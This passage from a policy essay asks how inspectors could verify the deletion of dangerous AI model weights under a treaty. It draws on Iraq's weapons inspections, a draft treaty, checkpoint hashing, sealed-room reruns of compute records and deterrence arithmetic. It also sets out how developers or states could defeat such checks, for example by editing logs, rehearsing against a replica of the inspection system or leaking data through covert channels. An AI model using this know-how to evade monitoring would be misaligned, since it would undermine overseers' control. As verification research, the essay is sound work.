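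UNMOVIC tried to narrow the range. It had information that Iraq held about 7,000 litres more than it had declared, and calculated that growing this much would have used about 140 kg of yeast extract, or 20 g per litre. Iraq said that 167 kg of yeast extract had been lost or stolen, which would have been enough for about 8,350 litres at the same rate. That amount was roughly consistent with the suspected undeclared production, but also with a real theft.

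Iraq said it had destroyed its leftover anthrax at Al Hakam, its main production plant, in July and August 1991. Samples from the disposal site contained live anthrax, but inspectors could not determine the quantity from them. UNMOVIC believed that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres to other sites during the war, and thought it unlikely that anyone would have brought it back to Al Hakam, where inspectors might visit at any time. It therefore had a "strong presumption" that the 10,000 litres still existed.

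The last step in this reasoning was the weak one, because Iraq could have given a false account of where it destroyed the anthrax and still have destroyed it. Iraqi scientists later told American investigators that in 1991 they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened of him to admit it. UNMOVIC may therefore have been right that Iraq's account was false but wrong to conclude from this that the anthrax had survived.

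### Why the last gaps would not close

All these reconstructions relied on a material balance, like the uranium accounting in South Africa:

remaining = produced + imported − used − destroyed

Iraq had owned more than 200,000 chemical and biological munitions. A 1% error in that total would have been 2,000 munitions, nearly four times the 550 mustard-gas shells Iraq said it had lost after the war. In July 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it had declared, but Iraqi officials took the document away. When UNMOVIC eventually obtained it, Iraq said the document left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed in 1991.

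That might have been true, but lost records had become Iraq's usual explanation. To support its claim that it had destroyed its paperwork on VX, Iraq produced handwritten notes of oral orders to destroy any evidence of VX. Inspectors had often been told that a document did not exist and then found it, so UNSCOM remained convinced that Iraq was holding more documents. Small quantities of weapons were also hard to dismiss. Iraq argued that the mustard gas in the 550 lost shells would have decayed long ago, but inspectors found a dozen similar shells at an old depot, and the mustard gas in them was still 94% to 97% pure.

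In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that the resolution required Iraq to disclose and the inspectors to verify, and that reversing these roles would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information. This rule was sensible for getting a government to give up weapons it still had, but if the weapons no longer existed, Iraq had to prove it with records and other evidence that it had already destroyed, or said it had destroyed.

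In February 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq should present any banned items it had or, if it had none, "credible evidence to that effect". A draft resolution in March, quoted by Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, would have given Iraq until 17 March to hand over its weapons and all information about those it had already destroyed. A government with no weapons and few records could have done little to meet that deadline. UNMOVIC had tried to be fairer by listing actions Iraq could take on each issue, but it conceded that defining every way to resolve an issue was often hard.

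Inspectors had more success with Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA (2003) reported that no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved as of December 1998, although Iraq had initially denied having this programme too.

### Why Iraq behaved as it did

One explanation is that Saddam wanted his neighbours to stay unsure whether Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that all senior Iraqi officials considered Iran their main enemy in the region. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s and had helped save his regime more than once. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react. But Iraq publicly insisted that it had no banned weapons, which fits poorly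 with this explanation.

The desire to end sanctions explains the destruction better. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group when it reported, called giving up the weapons a "tactical retreat", according to the Acronym Institute. On this view, Saddam gave up the weapons but tried to keep the means to make them again. This fits Iraq's early conduct well, since Iraq disguised Al Hakam as a civilian plant and buried the tooling for missile engines. Inspectors who suspected that Iraq was hiding something were right, at least until the mid-1990s.

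Fear of admitting earlier lies probably mattered too. Iraq's largest disclosure, in August 1995, made inspectors more suspicious and led to years of further questions, so officials had little reason to expect that more honesty would help. Scientists and managers also had reason to fear their own government, as the anthrax story suggests. These explanations are compatible, and different officials may have had different reasons.

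### "Unaccounted for"

UNSCOM called weapons "unaccounted for" when it could not establish what had happened to them. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a US research group, pointed out that this covered cases where documents were missing, physical evidence could not be measured, or Iraq's records contradicted each other. None of these problems shows that a weapon still exists. According to Inter Press Service, a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim concluded in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons has been eliminated".

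Critics say that governments took gaps in Iraq's accounts to mean that it had hidden weapons. Blix had cautioned the Council against jumping to that conclusion, although he said he could not rule it out. He also noted that many intelligence agencies were convinced the weapons existed, while inspectors could rely only on evidence they could examine and present in public. By March 2003, inspections had found no sign that Iraq had resumed banned chemical or biological work since 1998, which should have reduced the suspicion somewhat.

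The inspectors made the same mistake to some extent, as their conclusion about the anthrax shows. In their defence, they had reported a "good overall picture" in 1995 and been proved badly wrong within weeks. The Security Council's members also disagreed about what the gaps meant. A week before the invasion, the Congressional Research Service (2003) wrote that members seemed to agree that Iraq had not fully cooperated, but disagreed about whether to continue inspections or go to war.

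### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

The Iraq Survey Group worked from 2003 to September 2004, while Iraq was occupied and many former officials were in custody. The group judged, in its chapter on chemical weapons, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made more. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the group's broader finding that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", and that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. The group found no formal written plan for doing so.

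Even this was a judgement rather than a complete accounting. Duelfer acknowledged a small possibility that some weapons remained, and the group had already found a few old chemical munitions. By 2011, troops had found about 5,000 in all, equal to about 4% of the munitions Iraq declared for January 1991. They were made before 1991 and mostly corroded. The finds did not suggest an active programme, but they show that a search with full access to a country can miss thousands of munitions.

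### What a developer could learn from Iraq

A developer that learns a deletion treaty is about to take effect might wipe a dangerous model the week before inspectors arrive. It may only want to be rid of the model, much as Iraq said it wanted to avoid complications, but the inspectors can no longer check the file's hash, load the model to see whether it works, or watch the wipe. UNSCOM watched Iraq destroy 48 missiles in July 1991 and did not need to investigate them further, but it spent more than five years investigating the 85 that Iraq destroyed alone.

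An agreement should therefore forbid deletion between the day it is signed and the first inspection. That inspection should come quickly, because the wait gives thieves more time to steal models that are due to be deleted. Developers will also have deleted many old checkpoints in the ordinary course of business before a treaty was proposed. They should declare those deletions at the start, with whatever records they have, because an explanation offered only after an inspector has found a gap will look suspicious, as Iraq's did.

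The agreement should also let developers correct their declarations without heavy penalties. In December 2002 Iraq declared that it had no chemical or biological weapons. This was close to the truth, but the inspectors judged the declaration inadequate, and after eleven years of revisions few governments were inclined to believe it. If a developer lists three copies of its weights and reports a fourth a month later, inspectors should investigate, but a heavy penalty would discourage other developers from reporting copies they had left out. A fixed period for corrections without penalty might help.

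The same applies to individual employees. By Iraq's account, one engineer was found in 1993 to have kept a set of banned missile gyroscopes at home as a "souvenir". After the government announced an amnesty in 1995, people handed in more than a dozen gyroscopes. UNSCOM was not satisfied with the explanation, but the gyroscopes were real. A similar amnesty might lead researchers to hand in drives they had taken home.

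### No rubble to excavate

Inspectors in Iraq could dig up physical remains. An engine with the right serial number let them count one missile as destroyed, and debris could disprove a false account years later. In one case, debris showed that Iraq's claim to have destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time was false. Overwritten weights leave no such remains. A melted drive may carry a serial number, but that identifies only the drive, not the files that were on it. Inspectors would depend mainly on logs and witnesses to test a developer's account of when and how it deleted a model.

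Model weights also have no outside supplier who could tell inspectors how many copies exist, because a developer makes its own. The Scud count worked because another country had sold Iraq the missiles and could say how many.

UNMOVIC judged that any botulinum toxin Iraq still had from 1991 would no longer be active, so the gap in accounting for the toxin had become less dangerous, even though inspectors had not resolved it. A weights file on an intact drive works just as well after twelve years, although newer models may be more capable by then.

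## What could inspectors of a deletion agreement check, step by step?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty, but none of its fifteen articles requires anyone to delete a model. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. It would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored sites.

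Under the draft, people could go on using existing models, which it treats as acceptably safe. Scher and colleagues add that banning their use would be impractical, because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the training limit by mid-2025 and developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could stop people from using those models.

The draft is much stricter about chips. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction, and no government may destroy chips without oversight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same rule. A deletion agreement could borrow it and treat every registered weights file as still existing until inspectors certify otherwise. But weights, unlike chips, can be copied, so certifying that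 one copy was deleted would not rule out others.

Two longer studies of verification also do not address deletion. In one of them, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart examine how to locate AI chips, rule out a large training run and check that a tested model is the one in use. They come closest to deletion when they ask how a verifier could know about every running copy of a model. Their suggestions include keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre, encrypting them so that only certain chips can read them, and running one layer of the network at a central site so that no copy works without it. They call the last idea speculative because it fails if anyone can reproduce the missing layer.

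*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives inspectors four tasks: confirming how declared models and outputs were produced, confirming test results, accounting for the use of known data centres, and looking for hidden ones. All four concern computing on thousands of chips, so they don't cover a file of weights on an unplugged drive.

### A procedure for one closed model

We assembled the procedure below from parts of these proposals and the methods for wiping devices, destroying keys and questioning staff. Nobody has tried it as a whole. It assumes a trillion-parameter model whose developer has never released the weights.

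| Step | What it shows | Who could defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register a hash of every checkpoint during training | Which files existed, and when | A developer that trains an unregistered version | Keeping checkpoints for spot checks |
| 2. Freeze copying and deletion | No new copy has left through a monitored exit | Anyone who made a copy earlier | Suspended backups and repairs |
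| 3. Declare every copy | What the developer admits to having | A developer that lies or forgets | Staff time |
| 4. Compare the declaration with records | Forgotten copies and some false entries | Anyone able to edit the logs | Exposure of trade secrets |
| 5. Test the declared copies, then wipe or melt the devices | These devices no longer hold the weights | An engineer who has altered a drive | About a day of lost computing |
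| 6. Destroy the encryption keys | Nobody can read copies that depend on those keys | Anyone who saved a key or the decrypted weights | Encryption from the start of training |
| 7. Interview staff | Whether separate accounts agree | A small group with a rehearsed story | A few months of inspectors' time |
| 8. Protect whistleblowers | Little by itself, but a report can reveal a hidden copy | Someone who keeps a copy and tells nobody | Asylum, legal help and perhaps rewards |
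| 9. Keep monitoring large-scale computing | Nobody is running the model on the monitored chips | Someone with a few unmonitored chips | 1% to 10% of the price of the chips |

The first step, recording which checkpoints exist, has to begin years before anyone orders a deletion. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests a rule under which developers would commit to every checkpoint, and to the training data used between checkpoints, by giving only hashes to at least one independent body. For a 90-day run with one checkpoint a day, the hashes would take up 2,880 bytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would need about three hours and twenty minutes for each 12 TB checkpoint, and several cores could share the work.

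A developer could register hashes of meaningless files. Inspectors can guard against this by picking two consecutive checkpoints at random and rerunning the training between them to see whether the first leads to the second. The developer has to keep the checkpoints for this test, about 1,080 TB in all, or 54 drives of 20 TB each. Those drives would then be on the list for destruction. The MIRI draft would create more copies, because it lets the technical body demand checkpoints, including the finished model. An agreement that might later require deletion should have inspectors run their tests at the developer's site instead of sending copies to the technical body.

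The freeze in step 2 prevents the developer from wiping the model before inspectors arrive, as Iraq did with its missiles. It should also stop automatic backups and shipments of servers for repair.

The MIRI draft's timetable for declaring chips would be too slow for declaring copies of weights. Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters, with updates due every 90 days. Moving thousands of chips takes weeks, but a 2 TB file of weights can be sent over a fast network link in under half an hour. The developer should therefore submit its first list of copies within days, then have a longer period to correct it without penalty.

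Wiping is fairly cheap. If the model runs on 25,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, shutting them down for a day to wipe them costs about $1.2 million. The encryption in step 6 is also cheap if the developer starts it before training.

### Getting people to talk

If 200 employees have had access to the weights, interviewing each for two hours would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks for one team, before anyone compares the answers. The MIRI draft provides for American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers, but allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This would be a serious weakness in a deletion agreement, because an engineer who knows that the government has kept a copy is unlikely to mention it in front of a government observer.

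The draft's protection for whistleblowers is more useful. It forbids retaliation against them and their families, cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting, and obliges governments to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider paying them, but note that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country. The draft lists concealed chips, secret data centres and false declarations as violations worth reporting. It doesn't require anyone to declare weights, so hiding a file would not count as a false declaration, and a deletion agreement would have to add it to the list.

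Under the MIRI draft, inspectors acting on a tip may enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if every member of the Executive Council agrees. At first the council has two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The companion text requires only a majority of a 15-member council. Both texts allow at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, which may be enough for suspected data centres but not for every home or office where a drive might be.

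### Checking what the chips run

The last step in the table relies on a different kind of evidence. Inspectors who can't find a hidden copy may still be able to stop anyone from using it on monitored chips. Cankaya's design is one way to do this. It gives more detail than Cankaya's earlier paper on recording a cluster's traffic about how the two sides would examine the records.

It assumes the worst about both sides. The developer may be working with its government and every other company in the country to cheat, and the verifier may be trying to steal the weights. As in the earlier paper, the verifier receives only hashes of the traffic and later picks some of them at random to check. Each check would work like this:

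1. The developer feeds the data behind the chosen hashes into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
2. Each cluster reruns the job that the developer says produced the data, using the declared model and settings.
3. If all three reach the same verdict, it leaves the room in a fixed, very short form. Otherwise nothing leaves, and the two sides investigate.

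If the rerun gives a different result from the recorded one, the declared model may not have been the one running.

Cankaya also proposes that developers be allowed to run only models on an approved list, even internally. When inspectors certified a model's deletion, the governing body would also remove the model from the list, and any later use of it on monitored chips would be a violation that the checks could catch.

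If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, however large the cluster is. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. A developer that ran the deleted model on 8 of its 25,000 chips would be using 0.032% of the cluster. If every record covers an equal amount of work, 3,000 checks would have about a 62% chance of catching this, and 10,000 checks would have a 96% chance.

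Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 25,000 chips cost roughly $780 million, so the equipment would have to cost less than $78 million, and ideally less than $8 million. Cankaya also wants governments to be able to install the system within weeks or months using parts already on sale. But the design is a working draft, and engineers have yet to build some of its components, including a hard-wired device that would strip hidden signals from network traffic.

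The developer might also try to send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit such channels to below a few thousand bits a second, but not to close them completely. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a 0.5 TB copy of the model would take about 127 years. The system could therefore protect the weights despite small leaks, as long as guards stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

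### When cheating doesn't pay

A perfect defence against a national intelligence agency is probably out of reach. Cankaya argues that a treaty doesn't need one, because its members want to avoid being caught. The argument uses a model from cryptography, Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, who cheats only if the risk of exposure is low enough. If *d* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating is deterred when

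*d* × *C* > *G*

Suppose a hidden copy saves a company the $100 million cost of retraining the model. If exposure would cost the company $1 billion in fines and lost business, a detection rate just above 10% is enough to deter it. If the penalty is only the roughly $19 million that the FTC could seek for a year's violation, even certain detection would not deter it.

This risk model applies better to running a hidden copy than to storing one. If each day of use carries a 1% risk of exposure, a cheat who uses the copy every day for a year has a 97% chance of being caught. Someone who copies the file once and puts the drive in a safe takes most of the risk on that day. After that, the risk is mainly that someone else who knows about the copy will reveal it.

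The gain from hiding a copy also depends on the rest of the treaty. Without a limit on training, a hidden copy loses value quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, $2.8 million of computing could replace the $100 million model after two years. The FTC's $19 million would then deter a company that faced a 15% chance of detection. But the MIRI draft would ban both large training runs and research into more efficient ones. Nobody could legally replace the deleted model, so a hidden copy would keep its value for much longer. A treaty that combined deletion with such a ban would need better detection or heavier penalties than one that required deletion alone.

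Cankaya identifies two other difficulties. The first is that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the inspection system until an attack works reliably. The second is that inspectors can't tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Deterrence fails if governments can excuse any violation as a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as a violation would destroy the treaty. Cankaya cites the intelligence failures over Iraq as a warning and wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. With deletion, the usual innocent explanation would be a forgotten backup.

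*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to a partial solution from nuclear inspections, where refusing to cooperate can itself be a violation. A deletion agreement could likewise treat an unregistered checkpoint, a missing log or a locked room as a violation, because inspectors can establish these facts without proving that the room contained a copy. This would not address copies held by thieves or former employees, who are not parties to the agreement.

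### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has hidden a copy of the weights. Inspectors complete the whole procedure and find nothing. What probability should the government now give to a hidden copy?

If 200 of 1,000 developers have hidden a copy, a search that finds 60% of hidden copies misses 80 of them. 880 developers then pass, and about 9% of those still have a copy. If the search finds 90% of hidden copies, about 2.4% of the developers who pass still have one. The same arithmetic applies to a company that finds no evidence of a theft.

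| Share of hidden copies the search would find | Starting belief 5% | Starting belief 20% | Starting belief 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Nobody has measured the detection rate, so it is unclear which row of this table applies. The rate may well be high for a server left out of the inventory. It may be close to zero for one drive in the home of an engineer who has told nobody, in which case a search that found nothing would barely change the government's estimate of the chance that a hidden copy exists. To lower that estimate from 20% to below 1%, the government would need a search that finds about 96% of hidden copies.

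Searching again helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each find 60% of hidden copies would together find 84%. If neither found anything, the chance that a hidden copy exists would fall from 20% to less than 4%. But if both teams read the same logs and question the same people, they will probably miss the same drive, and the chance will stay near 9%, where the first search left it. Combining interviews with network records is therefore more useful than doing either one twice.

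Governments also start with different beliefs about whether a hidden copy exists. If a search with a 60% chance of finding such a copy finds nothing, an ally's estimate would fall from 5% to 2%, and a rival's from 50% to 29%. The two could agree on every fact in the inspectors' report and still disagree about whether to lift sanctions.

Governments could begin to measure the detection rate by having a willing developer hide dummy weights files in its own systems, in staff members' homes and with its cloud partners, then counting how many the inspectors find. If they found 12 out of 20, the best estimate would be 60%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 81%. A government that saw a 20% chance of a hidden copy before a real inspection would then put the chance at between 4.5% and 14% if the inspectors found nothing. The exercise would also overstate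 the detection rate, because employees hiding a dummy have less at stake than a state hiding a real model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for trials and simulated attacks on verification systems in general, and this exercise could be among the cheapest.

### Is deletion worth requiring if nobody can confirm it?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers the complete deletion of a dangerous model prohibitively difficult to verify, and concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training one. Deleting the model afterwards "would not resolve the problem", because other states might be unable to confirm the deletion even if they were told the truth.

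 Barnett also helped write the MIRI draft, so the two documents represent one group's view.

If inspectors cannot confirm deletion, the side that complies has the most to lose. When two rivals agree to delete similar models and only one does so, the other becomes the only one with such a model. Even if both comply, each may still suspect the other, and will have given up its model without gaining any assurance. A government that expects this will be tempted to keep a copy as insurance.

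There are still good reasons to require deletion. Nobody can steal a destroyed copy or restart it by accident. A company that keeps the model illegally can't openly sell it, assign a team to improve it or mention it to investors. Any surviving copy also becomes clear evidence of a violation. These benefits depend on governments treating the deletion as probable and planning for the chance that it failed.

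One way to plan for that is to control the chips that could run the model. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few, so governments would have to monitor even small clusters. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s would be too high for this purpose, because 16 H100s have 1.28 TB of memory between them, enough for the trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter. The limit would have to be six H100s to rule out the 0.5 TB version as well. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

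Their threshold is also set in calculations per second, but the size of the model a cluster can hold depends on its memory. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a defence against training spread over many sites, and that limit would suit this problem better. Even with that limit, someone could run the model slowly from the memory of ordinary servers.

Another possibility is joint custody, in which rival governments would keep one encrypted copy at a guarded site and divide the key, so that none of them could run the model without the others. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hardware, in which important AI infrastructure would sit in third countries that could seize it if a government left the treaty. A government might be less tempted to hide a copy of a model if it knew it hadn't lost the model for good. Inspectors would also have the original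 weights to compare with suspected descendants, and a developer that had promised to preserve its models could keep most of that promise.

With joint custody, as with deletion, governments would still have to establish that the developer had not kept another copy. A later agreement among the keyholders could also bring the model back into use. That may be an advantage if governments hope to use the model safely one day, but if they consider it too dangerous ever to run, they have a reason to destroy the drives instead.
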